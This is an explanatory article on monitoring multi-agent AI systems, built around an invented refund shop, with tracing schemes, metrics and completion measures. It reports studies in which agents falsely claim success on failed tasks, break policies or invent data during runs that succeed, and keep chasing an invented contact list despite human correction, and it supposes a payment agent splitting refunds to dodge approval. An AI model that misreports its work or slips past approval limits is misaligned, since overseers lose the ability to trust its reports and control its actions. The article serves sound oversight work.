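# Monitoring multi-agent AI systems: task completion, latency between agents, error rates and goal drift

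## What is system-level monitoring of multi-agent AI?

System-level monitoring of multi-agent AI means watching a group of cooperating AI programs as one system while they work, so that someone can step in when the joint work goes wrong. Companies increasingly split one job among several such programs, with one planning while others look things up, operate software tools or check results. Each program leaves its own activity record, but a job can fail even when every record looks fine, so the group also needs to be measured as a whole.

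### Agents, tasks and hand-offs

An agent is a program in which an AI model, today usually a language model, chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal that someone gave it. Most of the actions go through tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment instruction. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop that separates an agent from an ordinary script. The model reads the history of the work so far and picks a tool call. The program adds the call and its result to the history, and the model picks again. Each choice depends on what the last one returned, so nobody can write down the exact steps in advance. The history can also grow longer than the model can take in. The program then cuts some of it, occasionally including an instruction that still mattered.

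A task is a unit of work with a stated goal. It lasts from the request until the work ends, however many agents take part. The orchestrator is the agent or ordinary program that divides a task and assigns the parts. A hand-off occurs when one agent passes work, a result or an instruction to another.

A hypothetical online shop uses five agents to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. The planner, which is the orchestrator, reads the customer's message and assigns the work. An order-lookup agent finds the purchase, a policy agent works out whether the shop's rules allow a refund and for how much, a payment agent sends the money, and a checker confirms that the right customer received the right sum. A human must approve refunds above 200 euros before the money moves. Each request is one task, and a refund that passes smoothly through all five agents involves four hand-offs. The staff cannot read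 every exchange at this volume, so most of what they know about the system comes from measurements.

### Chains, orchestrators and parallel agents

Agents can pass work around in several arrangements, and each tends to break in its own place.

In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI*, an engineer's account from a company that sells monitoring software, gives a customer-service example in which a triage agent transfers the customer to a billing agent, which transfers them to a dispute specialist. The designer has to choose what information to pass on with each transfer. A full conversation history may exceed the next agent's input limit, while a summary drops details. If a dropped detail causes a mistake, the mistake appears in the receiving agent and looks like that agent's fault.

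Under central orchestration, the worker agents communicate only with the orchestrator, which assigns subtasks, collects the results and determines when the work stops. The typical failure is a wrong assignment, which leads a specialist to work on the wrong problem without making any errors.

Parallel agents work at the same time without exchanging messages, and a final step merges their outputs. This saves time, but no agent sees another's work before the merge, and the merge may not compare the outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, it simply joined them together. They also tested a form in which every agent can message every other. Five agents then form ten pairs, compared with four links between an orchestrator and four workers, and a message can go astray between any pair. The invented shop mixes two forms, with the planner at the top and results passing along a chain from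 order lookup to checker.

The arrangement has a large effect on results. Kim and colleagues compared these forms with a single agent under matched computing budgets, using models available in 2025. On financial analysis, central orchestration scored 80.8% higher than the single agent in relative terms. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent form did 39% to 70% worse. Part of the reason is visible in the logs. A single agent could craft an item in three turns, whereas the orchestrated system assigned one agent to research a recipe that was available instantly and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Those two agents could do their parts perfectly and still add nothing, so one agent's record cannot show whether dividing the work helps the system.

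### When every agent looks healthy

The engineer in Sentry's account had built a research system of three agents. An Advocate argued for a technical proposal, a Skeptic argued against it, and a Synthesizer, which saw both briefs but not the research behind them, was meant to write a balanced analysis. The analyses kept leaning to one side. The Advocate's searches each returned three or four solid data points, while the Skeptic's search terms matched the available material badly and returned one generic result. So the Skeptic wrote a thin brief, and the Synthesizer gave more weight to the Advocate's better-sourced one. The engineer found the cause only by opening the record of the whole task and reading the tool outputs at each step.

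Ordinary software monitoring would have found no problem, because the search ran, all three agents finished, and no operation returned an error. The fault was a mismatch between two inputs, which can only be detected by comparing them.

This single vendor anecdote shows that such cases occur, but not how often. The mechanism is general, though. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) separates faults inside one agent from faults between agents, and a success status can hide either kind. Its example of a fault inside one agent is an expense agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, while receipt parsing, policy check and submission all complete normally. The Skeptic's weak search also started inside one agent, but it caused harm at the boundary with another agent, which had done nothing unreasonable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for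 Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, makes the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe.

Many monitoring set-ups are not built to track the system as a whole. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists the usual gaps: operators count tool successes by tool but not by agent, check each agent's consistency from turn to turn but not consistency between agents, and rarely compute metrics over the full sequence of actions that several agents produce together.

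### Agent teams around 2000

Researchers encountered this problem long before language models. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes failures among synthetic helicopter pilots in a battlefield simulator. In one run, a scout and two attackers were to fly to a set point, where the attackers would land and wait. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the point, so it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. None of the three agents noticed, because each treated the others as being at the same stage of the plan unless it received a message to the contrary. Human observers immediately saw that something was wrong, but not what it was. Kaminka and Tambe had collected dozens of such failure reports, and by their preliminary count more than 30% involved a breakdown in relations between agents.

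Kaminka and Tambe's remedy, socially attentive monitoring, compares agents with one another to check that they relate to each other as they should. Checking whether the agents are getting closer to their goal is a separate kind of monitoring. The designer first writes down the possible plans as a hierarchy and marks those that the whole team must share. The monitor then infers from each agent's visible behaviour which plan it is following. For example, landing fits the plan "wait at the point", while flying on fits "fly the route". The monitor compares the agents' plans from the top of the hierarchy downwards and treats the first difference in a shared plan as a failure. The same behaviour often fits several plans, so the monitor can infer the wrong one. Kaminka and Tambe proved that in such cases one central monitor can guarantee either no false alarms or no missed disagreements, but not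 both. Under stated conditions, agents that watch certain key teammates can achieve both.

They also built an early metric for a team as a whole, the average time to agreement, which measures how long it takes after one agent switches to a new shared plan for the whole team to have the same plan again. They tested it on simulated football, where a match lasts 6,000 ticks. The defenders of their 1997 team needed an average of 57.5 ticks to agree without communication and 6.8 with it. For the 1998 team's defenders, whose agents observed the field better, the averages were 13.0 and 4.0. The match scores were consistent with the metric, since losing communication hurt the 1997 team's results significantly, while the drop in the 1998 team's results could have been chance.

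Kaminka and Tambe made clear, however, that agents can agree without making progress. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three helicopters keep waiting and still agree with one another. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among language-model agents in a public experiment. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the remaining agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover the list, although humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. A monitor that only compared these agents with one another would have found nothing wrong, so it also has to compare their behavior with the goal of the task.

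A second project from the early 2000s shows that knowing how a team works can make monitoring it much more accurate. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, by Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, describes Overseer, a program that tracked a simulated evacuation carried out by 11 to 20 agents from four research groups. Regular status reports from 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, so Overseer instead inferred the team's state from the hundred or so messages that the agents exchanged anyway. When it modelled each agent separately, it was right less than 4% of the time. When it also took into account that teammates normally share a plan, how long plans typically last and which steps normally trigger a message, its accuracy averaged 84%, ranging from 72% to 97% between runs. A human expert, one of the researchers, did about as well.

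A company that runs all its own agents can now log their messages directly, so saving bandwidth matters less than it did, but the gain from modelling the team together still matters. Overseer's assumption that every message between teammates is truthful is less sound now. The example of the agent with the contact list shows what can go wrong under that assumption when a model makes things up.

### Monitoring, evaluation and observability

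The shop checks its agents in three ways that are easy to confuse. Before launch, its engineers evaluate the five agents by running them on old refund requests whose correct outcomes they know. After launch, they monitor the running system with a dashboard that counts refunds above 200 euros sent without an approval, and somebody gets a message when the count rises above zero. The next morning, an engineer investigates one such refund by opening its trace, the linked record of everything the agents did for that task, and finds the hand-off at which the approval requirement disappeared. She can do this only if the system has observability, meaning that its records are good enough to reconstruct why something happened.

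Evaluating a multi-agent system before deployment is not enough. Sentry's engineer points out that three agents with five tools each, running in parallel and merging results, have far too many possible paths to test. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, evaluations of single agents cannot show how a larger group would develop, and the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models contain almost no tests of groups.

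Even a thorough check at the end of each task can also come too late to prevent unsafe actions along the way. In a small experiment, Wang, Pei and colleagues gave one tool-using agent 32 tasks, three times each, covering work such as order processing and incident recovery. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted a wrong decision, such as a skipped policy check. When repair began only after a final check had failed, the end state was correct in 99% of runs, but only 50% of runs avoided unsafe operations along the way. Interrupting the agent mid-run raised that share to 87.5%. The tasks were artificial and involved a single agent, so the exact figures will not carry over to a live system of five agents. The same problem will still apply, because a later correction cannot fully undo some actions. For example, a shop can ask for a mistaken refund back, but only after it has already sent the money.

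### Signals that can change a decision

An oversight signal here means a measurement that can change what a responsible person or an automatic safeguard does. The number of large refunds made without approval is an oversight signal because the head of payments can halt the payment agent in response. Most things software can count don't meet this definition. The number of words the policy agent writes per day, for example, would qualify only if somebody would act on it.

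*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or roughly 60 runs, no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the faulty information or plan. The percentages are approximate because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation. The study also covers only failures. Successful runs may contain plenty of contradictory evidence that turned out not to matter, and a monitor that reacted to all of it could overwhelm its operators. Still, more recording would not have prevented most of these failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that checks on components cannot replace a check on the whole system, likewise requires that feedback reach someone who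 can act on it.

Monitoring a multi-agent system relies mainly on four signals. Task completion is the share of tasks that reached their goal. For the shop, this means the customer received the correct refund; a report of success from the checker is not enough. Inter-agent latency is the time between one agent sending work and the receiving agent returning a usable response. A rise in latency may be the first visible sign that the policy agent is stuck. The error rate is the share of calls, hand-offs or whole tasks that failed, with the unit and the test for failure both stated. Goal drift occurs when behaviour moves away from the assigned goal without an authorised change to that goal. For example, the payment agent might start splitting a 260-euro refund into two payments of 130 euros, and no human sees either.

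## What must be recorded, and which metrics belong to each level?

An operator can compute these four signals only from records the system made while running. If the shop's software never recorded who approved each refund, the operator can't later count the refunds that lacked approval. Deciding what to record therefore comes before choosing metrics, because missing records are hard to recover once a task is over.

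### One refund from request to payment

A customer of the example shop returns a coffee machine and asks for a 260-euro refund. The program that receives the request gives it a task identifier, say R-4711, and opens a span, the record of one timed operation. This first span covers the whole task. Each later operation gets its own span, which records the task identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software can use these two identifiers to rebuild the trace as a tree.

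| Span | Start and end (seconds) | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task R-4711 | 0.0–31.0 | Customer's message | "Refund sent" | OK |
| Planner's turn | 0.0–4.0 | Customer's message | Instruction to find the order | OK |
| Order-lookup agent's turn | 4.2–9.2 | Instruction to find the order | Order found, price 260 euros | OK |
| Policy agent's turn | 9.5–18.5 | Order details | 260 euros due, human approval required | OK |
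| Payment agent's turn | 18.8–25.8 | "Refund 260 euros to this customer" | Payment sent | OK |
| Checker's turn | 26.0–31.0 | Order and payment receipt | Right customer, right sum | OK |

The whole-task span is the parent of the five turns, and each turn has its own child spans. In its turn, for example, the policy agent makes one model call to choose a search, a tool call to search the shop's rules, and a second model call to write the decision. The span for a model call records the input and output text, the exact model version and the number of tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually bill. The span for a tool call records the tool's name, its arguments, its result and a status code.

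Every status in the table is OK, yet the shop paid out 260 euros without the approval its own rule requires. The policy agent's output included this requirement, but it was missing from the payment agent's input. An engineer can see this because the trace records both the output and the input. If it recorded only outputs, the payment agent would appear to be at fault.

The identifier has to be passed along with the work. Inside one program, a tracing library usually does this automatically. Between two programs, the sender has to put the identifier into the message and the receiver has to read it out. If either step is missing, the receiver starts a new trace, and the engineer finds two fragments, one ending with a policy decision and one beginning with a payment. She can try to match them by time and amount, but that is guesswork when several refunds are in progress at once.

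Recording the model version in every span lets the engineer compare decisions before and after a model update. If a provider updates the model behind the policy agent, the agent's decisions may shift suddenly even though nobody at the shop changed the code.

### OpenTelemetry's shared names

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing and collecting such records, and many web services already use it. Its conventions for generative AI add common names for what agents do, so that one company's dashboard can read the records of another company's agents. Sentry's *AI agent observability* describes three main kinds of span under these conventions, which cover a model call, an agent's complete run and a tool call. In its example, a research agent searches documents, summarises them and then calls a tool that only transfers the work to a writing agent. The writing agent's span is nested inside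 the span for that tool call.

This nesting shows clearly who called whom, but a span's duration then includes the time of the agents further down. If the shop nested its agents in the same way, the planner's span would stay open until the checker had finished, and so would every span in between. The five agents' durations would add up to 96.5 seconds for a refund that took 31. A dashboard that ranked agents by total time would put the planner first, although it worked for only four seconds. Anyone who reads agent times from a trace has to know whether they include this extra time.

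OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* called the conventions emerging in 2025, when some agent frameworks had built-in instrumentation and others depended on separate tools. In July 2026, *Towards an Agent Operating System* still described their extension to agents as work in progress. A company that adopts the conventions now should store the version it used with its records, because a renamed field can otherwise look like a metric that has dropped to zero.

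*Towards an Agent Operating System* also points out that nobody has settled what the unit of observation should be, a problem that better names will not solve. A single model call is too small to judge, and a full run takes a lot of resources to examine. Judging an agent that behaves differently each time would fairly require many runs of the same task, but a live system handles each customer's request only once. A failure can also appear many steps after its cause, as when an outdated memory entry at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. Standard spans do not record how fresh a memory was. If the shop changed its return period last week and the policy agent retrieved the old rule, the span shows a successful retrieval. The shop can close this gap by recording the date and version of every rule that an agent reads.

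### Two ways of recording a team

Researchers have built recording tools for groups of agents in particular, and two of them differ in how they treat the hand-off.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) turns a run into a chronological list of standard events. These mark the start and end of the application, the start and finish of each agent, and every model call and tool use. The events are general enough to fit different agent platforms. They contain operational data such as the number of tool calls, resource data such as token counts, and the meaning of what the agents wrote. To capture meaning, software converts each model output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A detector trained on logs of the system's runs then checks for sequences that depart from the usual pattern.

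None of these events records when a message was sent or received. From such a log, the shop would know that the policy agent finished at 18.5 seconds and the payment agent started at 18.8, but it would have to work out from the agents' texts what had passed between them.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool built on OpenTelemetry that records hand-offs between agents. A session span covers the run, segment spans divide it into phases such as planning and coding, and agent-step spans show which agent acted in each phase. Model calls, tool calls, and the sending and receiving of every message also have spans. The two message spans identify the sender, receiver, channel and message, and include a short preview of the text and a hash, which is a fingerprint calculated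 from the text that changes if a single character does. The sender's tracing information can travel inside the message, so the tool can link the two spans even when the agents run as separate programs.

For refund R-4711, matching hashes would prove that the payment agent received exactly what the policy agent's side sent. They would not reveal the missing approval, because it was lost earlier, when the software turned the policy decision into a message. To find that fault, the shop has to compare the decision with the message, so it must keep the content of both, or at least the relevant fields.

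A developer adds llmmas-otel to an existing system by marking a few points in its code, and can use the same points to introduce faults, such as a dropped message, in test runs. Seyedghorban and colleagues tried it on a two-agent demonstration and on ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test software together. The ChatDev trial shows that the recording works on a realistic group of agents, at least in software development. The tool does not yet compare runs or rank likely causes, so a person still has to read the traces.

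### What today's records leave out

Most companies rely on the records their agent framework produces rather than building their own recording tools. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil-society groups, concludes in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a literature survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), compared 16 logging approaches on ten criteria. Three concern where an approach records, which can be across the whole run, at single calls to models and tools, or in communication between agents. Five concern what it records, which can be the context of the run, inputs and results, figures such as time and cost, stated reasoning, and permissions. The last two concern how it records, through code inside the agent software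 or interception at its outer boundary. Most approaches covered local activity well but were less consistent in covering reasoning, permissions and interactions between agents.

These gaps are a problem for the shop because the fault in R-4711 was a permission lost in an interaction. A log could hold every prompt, tool result and token count from that refund and still lack an "approved by" field. The shop should store a task record for each refund, with the goal, constraints, plan and any approved changes. Every payment span should refer to the approval in that record.

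A log can also include an agent's stated reasoning, which is less reliable. It can help an engineer see why the agent chose an action, but the model may not have followed the reasoning it wrote. Some tools also reconstruct likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues note that this reasoning is an inference about the agent. The log should label it as such.

Practitioners report similar trouble. In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), only 47% of 165 engineers and developers said they could easily trace a failure end to end through their systems. The most common blind spot, named by 62%, was agent behaviour, including what happens between agents. Monte Carlo sells observability software, so it has a reason to publicise such numbers, but the results are consistent with the gaps in the research tools.

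### Cost, privacy and records at other companies

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that recording everything quickly becomes impractical. Their example is a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call while its agents take on new clients.

Whether storage is a problem depends on scale. Suppose each refund at the shop involves ten model calls with 5,000 tokens of text each. At about four characters per token, that makes 200 kilobytes per refund, 400 megabytes a day and under 150 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop. A bank with long documents and millions of calls would need far more storage, and monitoring companies often charge far more for searchable data than a disk costs. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050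 IT and engineering professionals by the monitoring company Splunk. Observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored in 57% of organisations, and half had received a surprise bill for it that year. These figures cover observability in general, so agents account for only part of the bill.

Analysing the records can cost more than keeping them, especially when another AI model has to read them. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's filters on its models' outputs, which at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

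They also point to network security, where operators sample traffic, for instance one data packet in every thousand. Sampling is useful for estimating common patterns but bad for finding rare violations. At 2,000 refunds a day, a one-in-a-thousand sample leaves the shop with two traces. If three refunds a day go out without approval, the chance that a day's sample includes any of them is about 0.3%, so the shop would find one roughly once a year.

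The shop would do better to keep a short record of every refund, with identifiers, times, versions, amounts, approvals and status codes. It would keep the full text only for refunds above 200 euros, tasks that failed a check, and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives it a baseline of ordinary cases to compare with the problem cases. Some checks run only at the end, so the software has to hold every text until the task is over and then delete those not selected.

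This follows Srikumar and Nguyen's main proposal, to monitor most heavily where the risk is highest. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, an earlier Partnership on AI report by Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues, bases that judgement on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and the agent's affordances (what it is able to do). An agent that picks and combines its own tools needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed workflow. By these standards, the payment agent should have more detailed records than the order-lookup agent, which only reads a database.

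Storing full text also creates a privacy problem. The shop's traces would contain names, addresses, bank details and whatever customers write about themselves. *Soei* (2026), which examines monitoring tools for teams of coding agents, found 1,326 records containing secrets in its real-world data. It also found tools whose views had inconsistent rules about which fields to show. *Soei* therefore requires filtering data as it enters the store, since hiding a field on one screen leaves it readable everywhere else.

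Hashing protects account numbers less than it seems to, because anyone who knows their format can hash every possible number and look for a match. Deleting all personal data would go too far, because an engineer could no longer tell whether the money went to the right person. The shop can instead replace each customer's name and account with a code that stays the same throughout the trace, and keep the key to the codes elsewhere under stricter access. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a shared format for agent records should specify from the start what the records contain, who can read them and how long they are kept.

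The shop will never have some of the records. A model provider runs the models, a payment company moves the money, and a delivery firm knows whether the coffee machine came back, and each keeps its own log. The shop can record what it sends to and receives from these companies, but Wang, Sun and colleagues observe that such records contain less context about the agents, so someone has to link them to the right task afterwards. This is easier if the shop sends its task identifier with each request and the other company returns it. The same word can still mean different things in two logs. "Success" at the payment company may mean that it accepted the instruction, while the shop takes it to mean that the money is in the customer's account.

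### Metrics for an agent, a pair and the whole system

From these records, the shop can compute metrics at three levels. Metrics for a single agent help its developer. Metrics for a pair of agents describe hand-offs in one direction, such as from the policy agent to the payment agent. Metrics for the whole system describe what the customer gets.

Most of the usual software metrics are still worth keeping. AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, a guide from a foundation for open agent software, recommends tracking request rates, error rates and response times, and also recommends counting tokens. In its example, a company's sales agent kept hitting a usage limit late in its runs, after it had used most of its budget. The cause was the amount of raw text it pulled in, which nobody noticed until someone measured it.

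In the table below, the 95th percentile is the value that 95% of cases do not exceed. Verified completion means a check independent of the agents confirmed that the task met its goal within its constraints. A judge model is a language model that scores another system's work.

| Level | Metric | Unit | Denominator | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Failed tool calls | % | All tool calls by that agent | Repair the tool or withdraw it |
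| One agent | Tokens used | Tokens per turn | That agent's turns | Shorten its input or cap its spending |
| One agent | Turn time | Seconds, median and 95th percentile | That agent's finished turns | Change the model or add capacity |
| Pair | Inter-agent latency | Seconds, median and 95th percentile | Hand-offs from A to B with a usable response | Look for a queue or a slow step at B |
| Pair | Unanswered hand-offs | % | Hand-offs from A to B whose time limit has passed | Resend the work or give it to a person |
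| Pair | Lost constraints | % | Hand-offs from A to B that should contain a constraint | Change the message format and hold payments |
| System | Verified completion | % | All tasks due to finish in the period | Undo the latest change or keep it |
| System | Large refunds without approval | Count and % | All refunds above 200 euros | Halt the payment agent |
| System | Goal drift | % of tasks with an unauthorised departure | Tasks that a person or judge model compared with their task record | Pause the system and review its instructions |
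| System | Cost per success | Euros | Verified completions | Keep five agents or go back to fewer |

The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of metric. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds exceed 200 euros and therefore need approval, and that three of those go out without it. Those three are 3% of the refunds that needed approval but only 0.15% of all refunds, which looks like noise.

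A metric can also hide failures by leaving them out of its denominator. Latency covers only hand-offs that received a response, so if the payment agent stopped responding to the slowest tenth of its cases, its typical latency would improve. The dashboard should therefore show unanswered hand-offs next to latency. Similarly, cost per success must include the money spent on failed tasks, or a system with expensive failures will look cheaper than it is.

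### Why agent averages mislead about the system

A system's success rate can be well below the average of its agents' scores, so that average is a poor measure of the system's health. Suppose each of the five agents handles 98% of its tasks correctly, any one mistake spoils the refund, and the hand-offs themselves cause no errors. If the mistakes all fall on the same difficult refunds, the system gets 98% of refunds right. If they never fall on the same refund, it gets 90% right, and if they are independent, about 90.4%. The agents' scores are identical in all three cases, so the shop can tell which one it has only from records linked by task. If hand-offs can also lose information, as in R-4711, the success rate can fall below 90%.

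Agents' average times can also understate how long the system waits. Suppose the shop ran two agents in parallel, each taking 5 seconds for 90% of tasks and 30 seconds for the rest. Each would average 7.5 seconds. But the next step has to wait for the slower agent, so if their slow cases are independent, 19% of tasks will take 30 seconds and the average wait will be 9.75 seconds. The gap can be far larger in a system with many exchanges, since a small delay at one hand-off can affect every later step.

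An accurate system metric can still be misleading when the mix of tasks changes. In March, half of the invented shop's requests are simple returns and half are disputes. By June, the shop has added a simple return form to its website and receives many more easy cases, though the daily total is still 2,000.

| Task type | March: verified completions | June: verified completions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 1,488 of 1,600 (93%) |
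| Disputes | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| All requests | 1,650 of 2,000 (82.5%) | 1,748 of 2,000 (87.4%) |

The system became worse at both types of request, yet its overall completion rate rose by almost five percentage points, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The total correctly shows that more of the shop's customers got the right refund. But a manager who used it to judge a new model for the policy agent would keep a change that may have done harm.

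To remove the effect of the mix, the shop can apply June's rates to March's mix. Half of 93% plus half of 65% gives 79%, which is 3.5 points below March. This works only if the records include the task type and the shop assigns it from the customer's request before the agents start. If the planner assigns the type instead, a change to the planner's model can alter how tasks are classified and make the comparison invalid without any visible sign.

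### Measuring coordination

The metrics so far measure whether the agents finish the work and how much it costs, but not directly whether their exchanges were useful. The case for measuring usefulness is fairly strong, because Wang, Pei and colleagues cite research in which redundant messages did not necessarily improve results and excess communication could distract the agents.

GEMMAS, an evaluation framework published in 2025, aims to measure such waste. It represents a run as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows, and traces the paths information takes towards the answer. Its unnecessary path ratio is the share of those paths that contribute little or nothing. If a run has ten paths and four of them add nothing, the ratio is 0.4. Its information diversity score measures how much the agents' messages differ in meaning, since agents that repeat one another contribute less.

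The main evidence comes from tests on problem sets with known answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, GEMMAS found systems whose accuracy differed by only 2.1% while their unnecessary path ratios differed by 80%. The ratio can therefore help someone choose between two designs with similar accuracy, because the one with fewer unnecessary paths will probably be cheaper to run. These tests do not establish that cutting such paths makes a live system more reliable.

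The ratio is also hard to apply to the shop. On most days the checker confirms a payment that was already correct, so judged by those refunds alone, its path adds nothing. A team trying to minimise the ratio might remove the checker, which is needed when the payment agent sends money to the wrong customer. The ratio is more useful for finding duplicated work, such as two agents looking up the same order, than as a target for the whole system.

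## How is task completion measured, and when does it mislead?

Refund R-4711 ended with the message "Refund sent", a status of OK and 260 euros in the right customer's account, but it broke the shop's approval rule. Whether it counts as completed depends on the definition, and two reasonable definitions can give very different completion rates for the same day's work.

### The ways a task can end

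A reported completion means that the system or an agent has marked the task as finished. A verified completion has also passed an independent check against the task's goal and constraints. The shop's goal is to make the right decision, so if a customer returns worn shoes after the deadline, correctly refusing payment completes the task.

The shop should count the other endings separately. In a partial completion, a customer asks for refunds on a coffee machine and a grinder but receives only one refund. Early agents often failed this way. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) sorted 36 failures by GPT-4o on simulated retail requests in *τ-bench* and found that 19% were partial. In one, a customer wanted the wrong address fixed in all orders, but the agent stopped after checking one. An abandoned task stops without an outcome, perhaps because the customer no longer replies. In an escalation, the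 agents pass the task to a person, who finishes it. Human approval of a large refund is not an escalation, since the agents still do the rest of the work.

An agent can also complete a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that control an agent in a simulated physical environment. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success four times. In a payment system, a missing report may lead somebody to send the same refund twice.

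### What goes in the denominator

On one day at the invented shop, the agents report 1,900 of 2,000 tasks complete. Of the other 100, the agents escalate 60, customers abandon 25, and the agents report failure on 15. Suppose 1,672 of the completion reports are correct.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported completion, without escalated and abandoned tasks | 1,900 of 1,915 | 99.2% |
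| Reported completion, all tasks | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95.0% |
| Correct reports | 1,672 of 1,900 | 88.0% |
| Verified completion, without escalated and abandoned tasks | 1,672 of 1,915 | 87.3% |
| Verified completion, all tasks | 1,672 of 2,000 | 83.6% |

A developer can reasonably leave out escalations to measure how the agents do on the cases they keep. But that completion rate rises whenever the agents pass on more of their difficult cases, so the shop should calculate its headline rate over all tasks and show the escalation rate beside it.

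Rates of false claims have the same problem. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared what robot-controlling agents claimed with the results of an independent checking program. In one of its three set-ups, 37 of 75 attempts succeeded, and the agent wrongly claimed success in 13 of the 38 that failed. Those 13 are 34% of the failures, 17% of all attempts and 27% of the success claims. The last figure is the relevant one for deciding how far to trust an agent's claim of success.

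### Status codes and the state of the world

Cloudera, which sells data software, defines task completion in its *Metrics Reference Glossary* as a pass-or-fail check based only on the final task's status code. The check is immediate, uses almost no resources and catches crashes. R-4711 would pass it, and so would a refund of 26 euros instead of 260, as long as the payment tool ran without an error.

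τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, looks at the database instead. Its designers wrote each task so that only one end state is correct. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with that state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The agent gets 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise, however it worded its replies.

A live shop has no answer key, but it can build most of one from records that the agents cannot change. The order database shows the price, the payment company's ledger shows the amount and the recipient, and the warehouse records show whether the machine came back. For R-4711, all of these agree, because the customer received the 260 euros owed, but they don't show whether the payment was approved first. The check therefore also has to look in the task record for an approval dated before the payment. Yao and colleagues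 acknowledge this limit in their test, where an agent can score 1 after issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

An agent can reach the correct end state and still break a rule along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. They used a judge model to check each transcript against the policy and the correct answer for forbidden actions, invented policies or data, and claims about actions the agent had not taken. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation.

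That range probably overstates the danger for a payment system, because failing to answer a customer's question disqualified a run just as skipping an authorisation did. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand and also found faults in the test set, including contradictory scoring. So hidden violations are probably common, but the exact share is uncertain.

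Answer keys can be wrong too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Measured accuracy rose significantly on the remaining tasks. If the shop's check still uses last month's return period, it will mark correct refunds as failures.

### Claims of success that are false

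Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on a successor to τ-bench, of which 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed a success that had not happened, such as a refund missing from the database. In 44%, the agent admitted the problem, asked a further question or handed over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked.

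The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

False success also varied between settings, making up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the result. This suggests that a second check may help, though telecom was the only such setting and differs from the others in many ways, as Advani points out. At the shop, the equivalent would be a checker that looks up the payment in the payment company's ledger instead of reading a receipt supplied by the payment agent, as it does now.

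An agent may not use the evidence available to it before claiming that a task is complete. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents operated robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed runs and Codex in 71%. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. Checking each action and automatically retrying those that failed reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 75%, and the agents completed no more tasks than before.

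A task can fail even when every step succeeds. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, so the changes never reached the intended pull request.

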